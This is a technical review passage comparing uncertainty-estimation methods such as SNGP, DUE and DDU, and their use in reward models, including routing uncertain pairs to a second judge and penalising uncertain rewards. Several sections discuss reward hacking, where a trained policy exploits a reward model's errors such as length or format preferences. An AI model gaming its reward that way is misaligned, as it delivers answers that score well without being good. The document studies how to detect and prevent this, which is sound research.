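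The theorem behind SNGP concerns a network of L − 1 residual blocks in which no correction g_l stretches distances by more than a factor α, with α at most 1. If the input and the representation have the same number of dimensions, then

(1 − α)^(L−1) · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)^(L−1) · d(x, x′)

Each block can scale a distance by as little as 1 − α or as much as 1 + α, and these factors multiply across blocks. The table gives the two bounds for 12 blocks, the depth of the two-moons network.

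| α | Smallest factor | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 2,200 |
| 1 | 0 | 4,096 |

With α = 0.9, the guarantee is very weak. It allows two inputs 10 units apart to have representations only 10⁻¹¹ apart, in which case the kernel would treat them as the same input. It also allows inputs 0.001 apart to have representations 2.2 apart, which gives a correlation of 0.09 at a lengthscale of 1. The bounds for α = 0.1 are informative, but each block can then change its input only slightly.

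These are worst cases, in which every block shrinks or stretches the same distance as much as it can. A trained network may preserve distances far better, but only experiments can show whether it does.

In practice, the bound on the weights, c, is often set above 1, where the theorem no longer applies. Liu and colleagues set it to 6 for their image classifier, and van Amersfoort and colleagues set it to 3 for theirs. With any bound of 1 or more, a block may learn g(x) = −x, which makes its output, x + g(x), zero for every input. Liu and colleagues explain that the convolutional layers in image networks need a looser bound to keep their accuracy, partly because the usual estimate of their spectral norm is imprecise. For the dense layers of a transformer, the architecture behind language models, they found bounds between 0.95 and 1 sufficient.

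Other parts of the network are not covered by the bound or break the theorem's conditions. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each feature during training, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in trained networks, according to van Amersfoort and colleagues. SNGP does not limit this stretching. Image networks also reduce the number of dimensions, so some different inputs must have the same representation.

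The theorem also concerns distance between inputs as the network receives them, not distance in meaning. Liu and colleagues prove that a bound on input distance still implies a bound on distance in meaning as long as the ratio between the two is finite, but the implied bound can be much looser. If two medical instructions differ 100 times more in meaning than in wording, the smallest factor in the table becomes another 100 times smaller.

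### DUQ, DUE and DDU

DUQ, developed before DUE by some of the same researchers, is one of several other methods that obtain uncertainty from one pass through one network. It learns a centre for each class in the representation space and measures uncertainty by the distance from an input to the nearest centre. To prevent feature collapse, it penalises the network when the size of the gradient of its output with respect to the input departs from a fixed value. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that this penalty makes training 3.5 times slower than for an ordinary network. An ambiguous input that lies between two centres can also look as uncertain as an unfamiliar one. DUQ trains a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, so it does not extend to tasks with a numerical output, such as reward prediction.

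DUE, proposed by van Amersfoort and colleagues, keeps SNGP's spectral normalisation, extends it to batch normalisation, and replaces the random features with inducing points in the representation space. Its error bar in the gap between the two clusters stayed wide even with a million examples. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and training took only 3% longer than for an ordinary network. DUE also handles numerical outputs. In one test, it predicted how much a medical treatment would help each patient, and the variance of the difference between outcomes with and without treatment determined which cases to refer to an expert. Referring the most uncertain 10% left a root-mean-square error of 0.48, compared with 0.91 for random referrals and 0.76 for an ensemble that also referred its most uncertain cases. Uncertainty about the difference between two outcomes for one patient has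 the same form as uncertainty about the difference in reward between two answers to one prompt.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) do without the Gaussian process. They train a classifier with residual connections, spectral normalisation and an ordinary output layer, then fit one Gaussian to the representations of each class. They treat a low overall density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty and use the spread of the classifier's predicted probabilities to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The logarithm of a Gaussian density keeps falling with distance, so the epistemic measure does not saturate, but like a raw distance it has no natural conversion into units of reward.

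Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether these methods can distinguish ambiguous examples from unfamiliar ones. They used several models to select which handwritten digits to label next, from a pool with 60 ambiguous images for every clear one. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while an ordinary network that selected digits using its predicted probabilities never exceeded about 50%. SNGP and DUQ also did much worse than DDU. The researchers attribute SNGP's poor result to the fact that it does not model the covariance between the scores of different classes. A reward model has a single score, so this limitation would not affect it.

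### The original tests

Most direct tests of SNGP date from 2020 to 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. They use image classifiers and BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards. The table shows how well each version of the network separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs in Liu and colleagues' tests, averaged over ten training runs. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of 100 kinds of object, and the assistant requests are from the previous section's ensemble comparison.

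| Training data and unfamiliar data | Ordinary network | Spectral normalisation only | Gaussian-process layer only | SNGP | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.814 |
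| Assistant requests, out-of-scope requests | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| Known bacteria, newly discovered bacteria | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.671 |

On photographs, nearly all of the improvement comes from the Gaussian-process layer. Adding spectral normalisation to it changed the score by between −0.004 and +0.011, and even the largest change is within the variation between training runs. A small effect is unsurprising because the constraint was loose (c = 6). On the assistant requests, the only language task, the Gaussian-process layer and spectral normalisation both helped, and the gain from using them together was roughly the sum of their separate gains. SNGP did better than ensembles when the unfamiliar photographs looked very different from the familiar ones, but worse when they were similar, as with the two CIFAR collections.

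Other laboratories did not fully reproduce the image results. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, Liu and colleagues report 0.960 for SNGP, but van Amersfoort and colleagues and Mukhoti and colleagues both obtained 0.940. Mukhoti and colleagues also measured 0.944 for an ordinary network, 0.977 for an ensemble of five, and 0.979 for DDU. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured 0.958 for DUE, which is above their own SNGP result but slightly below the one Liu and colleagues reported. Differences of 0.02 between methods therefore mean little unless the same team ran both.

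SNGP also appeared to improve calibration. On CIFAR-100 photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar effects, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.258 for an ordinary network, 0.146 for an ensemble and 0.060 for SNGP. Part of this advantage may come from tuning σ on held-out data. Liu and colleagues note that σ acts much like the constant in temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all of a network's scores by one number. When Mukhoti and colleagues applied temperature scaling and measured calibration on undamaged photographs, the gap on CIFAR-10 was 0.009 for an ordinary network and 0.018 for SNGP. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.046 for the ordinary network and 0.043 for SNGP.

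### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A model can be good at recognising unfamiliar inputs but poor at recognising its own wrong predictions, or the reverse. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested how well models recognise wrong predictions. They damaged photographs in 15 ways at five levels of severity and measured how well each method's uncertainty separated correct from incorrect classifications. They also tested networks that labelled every pixel of simulated driving scenes as the light faded and the rain grew heavier. In the table, 0.5 again means guessing.

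| Method | Damaged CIFAR-10 | Damaged CIFAR-100 | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | Training failed | Training failed |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only single-pass method that consistently beats an ordinary network's predicted probabilities. Their results support this for the damaged photographs, but SNGP did slightly worse than the ordinary network on the driving scenes. It also did worse than the ensemble on all three datasets.

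DDU came last, although it had been the best single-pass method at recognising unfamiliar inputs. On the driving scenes, its uncertainty was worse than guessing. Its density depends only on where the input's representation lies, not on the prediction. But how unusual an image is doesn't determine how hard it is to classify. SNGP's uncertainty comes from its predictions, so it reflects both distance from the data and distance from the decision boundary. If an agent optimises a learned reward, a penalty based on density alone would discourage it from giving unusual answers even when the reward model scores them correctly.

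Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the constraints, using small networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on rotated ones. Stronger constraints had no clear benefit for SNGP or DDU, and with DUQ a stronger penalty went with worse uncertainty estimates (a correlation of −0.83). If preserving distance were what made the estimates good, stronger constraints should have helped. The researchers suspect that straight-line distance between images is not a meaningful measure of how different they are.

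Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, separated the effects of residual connections and the bound on the weights. They tested DUE and a density-based method, not SNGP. Most of the reduction in feature collapse came from the residual connections, which many networks already have. Adding the full constraint improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs on simple tasks such as handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on harder ones such as CIFAR-100 and images of tissue samples.

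The constraint also made predictions less accurate on shifted data. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that a network forced to retain irrelevant features may rely on them. In their example, a network is trained on plain digits and tested on coloured ones, and preserving colour information lowers its accuracy. The same trade-off applies to reward models, because the features that show an answer is unfamiliar may have nothing to do with how good it is.

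Pretraining the network mattered more. When Charpentier and colleagues started DUE from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, its average score for detecting unfamiliar inputs rose from 0.80 to 0.90. Replacing the RBF kernel with a Matérn or another standard kernel had little effect. This fits Liu and colleagues' observation that the lengthscale also had little effect. When a network can reshape the representation, it largely determines which inputs count as similar, leaving the kernel little influence.

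### Comparisons from 2026

Recent reviews still rank deep ensembles first for quality and value single-pass methods mainly for needing little computation. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call deep ensembles the gold standard. They rate DDU, DUQ and DUE as top-tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and group SNGP with methods that put a Bayesian last layer on an ordinary network. Their rating is generous for DUQ, which scored below an ordinary network in all three CIFAR-10 tests by Mukhoti and colleagues.

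Newer benchmarks also show a difference between detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong predictions. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet with a common network design. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at declining examples that the model was likely to get wrong, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting images very unlike the training set.

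## Distance-aware reward models for language

An SNGP output layer can be added to a large language model as easily as to a small classifier, because its only input is the last vector the network computes. Xu and colleagues added one to Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the layer's uncertainty estimates to decide which pairs of answers to send to a slower, more accurate judge. Other researchers use uncertainty estimates that need less computation, and several lower uncertain rewards directly during language model training.

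### Sending uncertain pairs to a second judge

Xu and colleagues argued that comparisons leave the uncertainty of a single reward ill-defined, so they trained a preference model. It outputs a logit g, which estimates how much higher the first answer's reward is than the second's. The training set, HelpSteer2-Preference, has 6,766 comparisons, with another 352 for validation. Because the order of the answers can affect the output, they trained the model on every pair in both orders. At test time, they average the two outputs after reversing the sign for the swapped order.

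The output layer has 4,096 random features. After two passes through the data, a third pass with fixed weights computes the covariance matrix Σ of the output weights. For a pair with features φ, the final estimate of the lead is

lead = g / u, where u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ) and λ = 10

The term φᵀΣφ is the epistemic variance of the logit. If u is above a chosen threshold, the system replaces this estimate with a verdict from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger language model that writes out its reasoning first.

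The Gaussian-process layer hardly changed accuracy. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning, the SNGP model scored 87.3% and an otherwise identical model with a linear output layer scored 87.7%. On RM-Bench, whose 11,943 comparisons often pair a better answer with a worse but more attractively written one, the SNGP model scored 68.0% and the linear model 68.7%.

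The next table shows accuracy when R1 judged some of the pairs. Random routing sends R1 the same number of pairs but picks them by chance.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
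| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, R1 was 5.0 points more accurate than the preference model. Sending R1 the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs gained about two thirds of that advantage, while sending random pairs gained less than a fifth. On the ordinary chat questions, the combination reached 98.3% accuracy with 42.5% of all pairs sent to R1, compared with 95.8% for the preference model alone and 95.5% for R1 alone. On safety questions, random routing was more accurate than uncertainty-based routing (91.6% against 90.0%).

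Uncertain pairs also take R1 longer to judge. The most uncertain 24.1% of RewardBench took 540 seconds in total, while the same number of random pairs took 361. Uncertainty routing was still more efficient, reaching 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

### What dividing by u does

The whole gain in accuracy comes from R1. Since u is never below 1, dividing by it pulls the lead towards zero without changing its sign. A logit of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence that the first answer is better. With u = 1.45, the lead becomes 1.38 and the confidence 80%, but the first answer still wins. To bring the confidence down to 55%, u would have to be about 10. (Averaging the two orders can change the winner, but only if the model contradicts itself when the answers swap places.)

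Setting λ = 10 exaggerates the shrinkage. The usual SNGP correction uses π/8, or about 0.39, which would give the same pair u = 1.02 and a confidence of nearly 88%. The value of λ does not affect routing, because it does not change how pairs rank by uncertainty.

The published settings also show how familiar the benchmark pairs were by the model's own measure. Before any training data, the variance of each logit would be about 1,000, which gives u ≈ 100. Because there are only 4,096 features, the training data reduce the variance even for unrelated inputs. But according to the formula for Σ, a pair whose features had nothing in common with those of the training pairs would still have a u of at least 3.6. On both benchmarks, about 98% of pairs had a u below 1.45, and none reached 10. These pairs include RM-Bench's programming questions, on which the model was right only 54% of the time, so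 the absolute size of the uncertainty gave little indication that the model was close to guessing.

The ranking by u was more useful, since accuracy fell as u rose on both benchmarks. Xu and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹³⁶, but with thousands of pairs, p-values that small correspond to a rank correlation of only about −0.2.

### Random routing as the only baseline

Routing by u beat random routing, so u carries some information about where R1 helps, but this does not show that the information comes from distance awareness. The largest gains on RM-Bench were in mathematics (from 59.5% to 83.5%, with 44.1% of pairs sent to R1) and programming (from 54.2% to 78.3%), where R1 is far stronger than the preference model. A rule that sent every mathematics and programming question to R1 would also beat random routing, but Xu and colleagues did not test such a rule.

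They also did not test sending R1 the pairs whose logits are closest to zero, which needs no Gaussian process. They expect this to work less well, because a logit near zero can mean that the two answers are about equally good and the choice is a matter of taste, which a second judge cannot settle. This is reasonable, but a logit can also be near zero because the model failed to detect something that R1 would detect.

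The study includes no ensemble, dropout or linear-head baseline and leaves other uncertainty methods to future work. It also doesn't test a version without spectral normalisation. According to the appendix, the normalisation applies to one linear layer in the model's last transformer block (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). The distance-preservation theorem requires a bound on every block, so its guarantee doesn't apply here. Any distance preservation in the other 31 blocks comes from pretraining and residual connections, which every Llama model has.

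### Routing during reinforcement learning

Some forms of reinforcement learning need only the leads between answers, which a preference model supplies. Xu and colleagues drew four answers to each prompt and computed each answer's advantage, which is its average lead over the other three. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. R1's verdicts count as leads of 2, 0 or −2.

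The policy also started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained once on 19,456 prompts. Other language models then judged the results on three public benchmarks. The first two score columns are win rates against older GPT-4 models, with the second adjusted for answer length. The third is a rating out of 10.

| Training | Pairs sent to R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
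| None | – | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| Preference model only | None | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs to R1 | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| Random pairs to R1 | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| Uncertain pairs to R1 | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs to R1 | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Most of the improvement comes from the preference model alone. Uncertainty routing adds at most 1.7 points on Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals are about two points either way. It beats random routing in most comparisons, but the differences are too small to be conclusive.

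The routing rates also suggest that the policy stayed close to familiar text. A threshold of 1.35 sent 24.1% of RewardBench pairs and 26.7% of RM-Bench pairs to R1, but only 6.6% of the pairs that arose during training. Either the policy's answers resembled the judged ones, or the model failed to detect the difference. The first explanation is plausible because the policy started from a standard model and had only one pass of training. If it is correct, the experiment provides little evidence about heavily optimised policies, whose answers are the main reason for wanting distance-aware uncertainty.

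Dividing by u alone would not have restrained such a policy. With the threshold at 1.35, a predicted lead of 2 can shrink only to 1.48 before R1 takes over, so training would still make an overrated answer more likely. Preventing this depends on R1 judging the answer correctly.

### A Bayesian linear head on frozen embeddings

A cheaper method leaves the language model's weights fixed. The model converts each prompt and answer into a vector z, called an embedding, and a linear layer, or head, computes the reward:

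r = θᵀz

The uncertainty concerns only the weights θ, which start with independent Gaussian priors of mean 0 and variance 1/λ. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the SNGP formula.) Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison depends on θᵀ(z⁺ − z⁻), where z⁺ is the winner's embedding and z⁻ the loser's. Fitting θ is therefore logistic regression on the differences d = z⁺ − z⁻. The Laplace approximation gives θ a posterior covariance of H⁻¹, where

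H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The sum runs over the comparisons, and p is the fitted probability of the observed choice.

The predicted lead of a new answer with embedding z over one with embedding z′ is θᵀ(z − z′). The variance of a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian weights follows directly from their covariance, so

Var(lead) = (z − z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z − z′)

This is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. Before any comparisons, the covariance between the rewards of two answers is

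E[(θᵀz)(θᵀz′)] = zᵀz′ / λ

and the covariance between two leads with embedding differences d and d′ is dᵀd′ / λ. Multiplying out dᵀd′ gives the four terms of the pairwise kernel of Houlsby and co-authors. A standard matrix identity then turns the variance of a new lead, with embedding difference d*, into the usual Gaussian-process form

d*ᵀd* / λ − k* (K + W⁻¹)⁻¹ k*ᵀ

where K holds the prior covariances among the judged leads, k* those between the new lead and the judged ones, and W the weights p(1 − p) on its diagonal. The practical difference between the two forms is size. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, H has about 17 million entries however many comparisons there are.

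*RewardUQ* tests a simplified version of this method that drops the factors p(1 − p), so that a program can update H after each new comparison without recomputing the whole sum. Dropping them makes the error bars too narrow in well-observed directions. Suppose 99 comparisons all have the same difference vector of length 1, and λ = 1. The simplified formula gives their lead a standard deviation of 0.10. With the factors included, the standard deviation is 0.20 if the fitted probability is 0.5, and 0.32 if it is 0.9.

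Linear heads also have a blind spot that matters for reinforcement learning. Suppose an embedding has two features. The first measures how helpful an answer is, and the second measures how garbled it is. In all 99 judged pairs, the winner was one unit more helpful and neither answer was garbled at all. The table uses the simplified formula with λ = 1.

| Comparison | Difference in (helpfulness, garbling) | Standard deviation of the lead |
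|---|---|---|
| Two fluent answers, one slightly more helpful | (1, 0) | 0.1 |
| Two fluent answers, one far more helpful | (5, 0) | 0.5 |
| A badly garbled answer and a fluent one | (0, 10) | 10 |
| Two badly garbled answers, one slightly more "helpful" | (1, 0) | 0.1 |

In the last row, both answers are far from anything people judged, but the garbling cancels in the difference between them. The head is built on the assumption that helpfulness has the same effect on reward in garbled text as in fluent text. An RBF kernel with a lengthscale and prior variance of 1 doesn't require this assumption, and would give the difference in reward a standard deviation of 0.89.

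Methods that compare several answers from the current policy are vulnerable to this problem. If the policy has drifted into garbled text, all its answers share the drift, and a linear head can still be confident about the reward differences between them. Comparing each answer with a fixed reference, such as a human-written answer, would reveal the drift because the reference does not share it.

### Four sources of error bars compared

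*RewardUQ* sets the Bayesian linear head against three methods that measure disagreement:

- 20 small neural networks that all read the same frozen embedding
- eight LoRA adapters, each a small set of trainable changes to the language model's own weights
- a language model trained directly on comparisons, with dropout before its last layer to produce 20 varied predictions

The linear head is the only kernel method in the comparison, which includes no model with a local kernel, such as SNGP. The results therefore can't show whether reverting to the prior improves reward models.

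The researchers used general-purpose Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters as base models. They also used Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that the developer Skywork had already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. They fitted each method to three datasets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench.

The researchers measured calibration in two ways. One metric is the gap between predicted probabilities and the frequencies with which the predictions came true. The other measures how far those frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds. Extremely wide bounds would do perfectly on the second metric, so the paper also counts how often a model is confident, meaning that the reward intervals of the two answers do not overlap. Its main score combines confidence with accuracy:

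score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of true and false predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them.

This score can favour a model that is confident in every prediction. For example, two models might each be right on 80 of 100 comparisons. The first is confident every time and scores 80/84 − 20/36 = 0.40. The second is confident on 44 comparisons, is right on 40 of those, and scores 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37. Its confident predictions are right 91% of the time, compared with 80% for the first model, yet it ranks lower. The researchers reduce this risk by first rejecting poorly calibrated settings when they tune each method.

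The linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the small networks on one of the three training sets. Model size and the choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. The linear head and the small networks, which cannot change the embedding, did much better on the Skywork models than on plain Qwen 3, where they did worse than the two methods that adjust the language model itself. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

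It makes sense that the base model matters if we view the linear head as a Gaussian process. The kernel is the inner product of two answers' embeddings, so the base model determines which answers count as similar. Charpentier and colleagues found much the same with photographs, where pretraining mattered more than the choice of kernel.

The error bars are also harder to interpret when the base model has already been trained on preferences. H includes only the comparisons used to fit the head, not the 26 million that shaped the embedding, and its calculation assumes the embedding is exactly right. If the earlier training made the model insensitive to some fault, the head's error bars don't include any uncertainty about that fault. *RewardUQ* also leaves out reinforcement learning so that training details don't affect its assessment of the uncertainty estimates.

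### Penalties based on embeddings

Zhang and colleagues built their worst-case training method on a linear head's uncertainty. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compared this method with an ensemble penalty and a new method, SignCert-PO, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained policies against small reward models and measured how often a stronger "gold" judge preferred the policy's answers to reference answers. The first four rows of the table are for Reddit summaries, and the last two are for general instructions. Pythia and Qwen2.5 are families of small open-weight models.

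| Policy | Before training | No penalty | Ensemble penalty | Zhang and colleagues | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
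| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

Zhang and colleagues' method clearly beat training without a penalty in four of the six settings, roughly matched it in one and did worse in one. It also beat the ensemble penalty in four settings, but the ensemble was at a disadvantage because its three members were smaller models, to keep the total size comparable. Some of the results come from a single training run. Together, the results give modest support to uncertainty estimates that account for where the judged examples lie.

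SignCert-PO did better still, and it does not use the judged examples at all. It starts from the observation that, with a linear reward head w, an answer's advantage is

A = wᵀ(h − h̄)

where h is the answer's embedding and h̄ the average embedding of all the answers sampled for the same prompt. If w could be wrong by any vector of length up to ε, the advantage could be wrong by up to ε‖h − h̄‖. The method moves each advantage by that amount in the unfavourable direction:

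A − ε‖h − h̄‖ if A is positive

A + ε‖h − h̄‖ if A is negative

With ε = 0.25, an answer with an advantage of 1 and a distance of 5 from the average gets an adjusted advantage of −0.25, so training makes it less likely. Unlike division by u, this adjustment can reverse the direction of an update. An equally unusual answer with an advantage of −1 gets +0.25 and becomes more likely, so the adjustment is not consistently cautious. The method sets ε so that the advantages of a chosen share of answers change sign. That share was 40% in one set of experiments.

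The quantity ε‖h − h̄‖ is the standard deviation that a Bayesian linear head would assign to the advantage before training on any comparisons, if each weight had a prior standard deviation of ε. It measures how much an answer differs from the policy's other answers rather than from the judged answers. The method using it beat the method of Zhang and colleagues in all six settings, which suggests that information about where the comparisons lie was not the main source of the benefit. But the two methods also differ in how they apply the uncertainty, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of that information.

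Subtracting h̄ from h removes any drift that all the answers share, as it does for the linear head, so SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. When Ono and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.001, the gold score collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO.

### Penalties based on learned variance or disagreement

Other methods train a network to predict how uncertain a reward is. The reward model in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) learns from comparisons to output a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. The loss raises the standard deviation when the model predicts the wrong winner and lowers it when the model is right, but nothing in the loss forces the standard deviation to rise for text unlike the training set.

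Sun and colleagues do not subtract the standard deviation itself. They subtract ten times the average overlap between an answer's reward distribution and those of other recent answers. For two answers with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the overlap is

√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 4(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Sun and colleagues also measured the model's uncertainty about a dataset as the average overlap among the reward distributions of the answers in it. The overlap was higher for unfamiliar mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than for ordinary chat, while the disagreement of an ensemble of five hardly changed. But a higher overlap does not necessarily mean larger standard deviations, because overlap also rises when the mean rewards are closer together.

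A small policy's win rate against GPT-4o peaked at 54.7% with the overlap penalty, compared with 49.1% with an ordinary reward model and 50.3% with the lowest score in an ensemble. It peaked after 960 training steps with the penalty, compared with 640 with the ordinary model.

The formula can still penalise an overrated answer less than an ordinary one. Suppose all recent answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Another answer like them overlaps completely and loses 10 points. An unusual answer with mean 5 and standard deviation 5 has an overlap of 0.49 and loses only 4.9, so its lead over the ordinary answers grows from 5 points to about 10. The overlap also depends on reward differences across prompts, although preference comparisons do not fix the level of reward for each prompt. The better results may therefore come partly from how the penalty reshapes the scores in general. Penalising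 the standard deviation directly, which is closer to a lower confidence bound, worked less well.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, learn an interval instead. Their reward model predicts quantiles of the numerical ratings that answers received, and a held-out set of ratings determines how wide the interval must be to contain the true rating 90% of the time. The width reflects learned scatter, not distance from the data. During training, the method multiplies each advantage by

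S / (S + N)

where S is the estimated variance of the true rewards within the group and N is a noise variance calculated from the width of the answer's interval. If S is 4, an answer with N = 4 keeps half of its advantage and one with N = 36 keeps a tenth.

The 90% guarantee holds only if new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ratings, and optimisation changes the distribution of answers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but their experiments use fixed datasets and they leave thorough tests in reinforcement learning to future work. On the half of each test set with the narrowest intervals, their model explained 54% of the variance in helpfulness ratings on HelpSteer and 79% on UltraFeedback, compared with 53% and 77% for the best alternative.

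Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, vary the strength of the KL penalty from answer to answer. Their training objective is

reward − σ² log(π / π₀)

where π and π₀ are the probabilities of the answer under the current and starting policies. In one version, σ² is the variance of the scores from ten reward models. In another, a language model gives a range of plausible scores and σ² is calculated from its width. Neither measures distance from the training data. In a simulated choice among three options, allowing for variance reduced the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. With language models, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies by each method and found that true reward varied less from run to run when the penalty depended on σ².

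The simulation assumes that reward errors are independent and have known variances. If ten reward models instead share an error and all overrate an answer by the same amount, σ² is zero and so is the KL penalty, which then places no limit on how often the policy produces that answer. A fixed KL penalty would at least slow the policy's shift toward it.

Another approach changes the reward model without penalising uncertainty. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the reward from a small number of non-negative factors, each with a learned distribution. On comparisons where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. A policy trained against an ordinary reward model could exploit a preference for length even if the model's error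 bars were narrow.

| Study | Source of uncertainty | Depends on distance from the judged data? | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Gaussian-process layer over pairs | Yes, in the learned representation | Shrinks leads and calls a second judge |
| Zhang and colleagues | Linear head | Partly, mainly in unfamiliar directions | Plans for the worst plausible reward |
| Ono and colleagues | Distance from the policy's other answers | No | Shrinks or reverses advantages |
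| Sun and colleagues | Learned variance | No | Subtracts overlap from the reward |
| Pan and colleagues | Learned interval | No | Shrinks advantages |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Disagreement or a stated range | No | Varies the KL penalty |
| Duan and colleagues | Learned distributions over factors | No | No explicit penalty |

Only the first two use a form of distance from the judged data, and neither combines a local kernel with a penalty on unfamiliar answers. A direct test would be to train two policies against the same SNGP reward model, one with a lower confidence bound and one without, until the true quality of the policy without the bound began to fall.

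## Does distance from the data track the novelty that matters?

A distance-aware error bar is useful if a reward model makes more mistakes farther from the judged examples. But distance can overstate the risk of a mistake when someone rewrites an answer completely without changing its value, and understate it when changing one digit makes a good answer bad. It can also understate the risk when an agent drifts too slowly for the distance to stand out, or changes something that the model's features don't record.

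### Far but harmless

A good paraphrase changes most of an answer's words but not its value. Similarly, new lighting changes nearly every pixel in a robot's camera image without changing the task. *DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) tested a robot policy in simulation under changes in lighting and camera view. The policy completed 94.8% of its standard tasks and 96.0% of tasks with different lighting, but only 41.5% of tasks with a different camera view. An error bar based on pixel distance would widen for both changes, although only the change in camera view reduced the success rate.

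Unneeded uncertainty can push a language model to copy the wording of judged answers. Suppose a judged answer and its paraphrase both have an expected reward of 1, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.9. A lower confidence bound with k = 1 scores them at 0.7 and 0.1, so training on this bound would favor the judged answer's wording.

Some changes that don't matter to people do mislead reward models. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote RewardBench comparisons in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. An ordinary reward model's accuracy on chat questions fell from 93.6% to 78.3%. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct solution always gives its result in a box, and the incorrect one gives it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. A wider error bar would have been justified after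 the swap, even though no solution had become worse, because the model had come to rely on the format.

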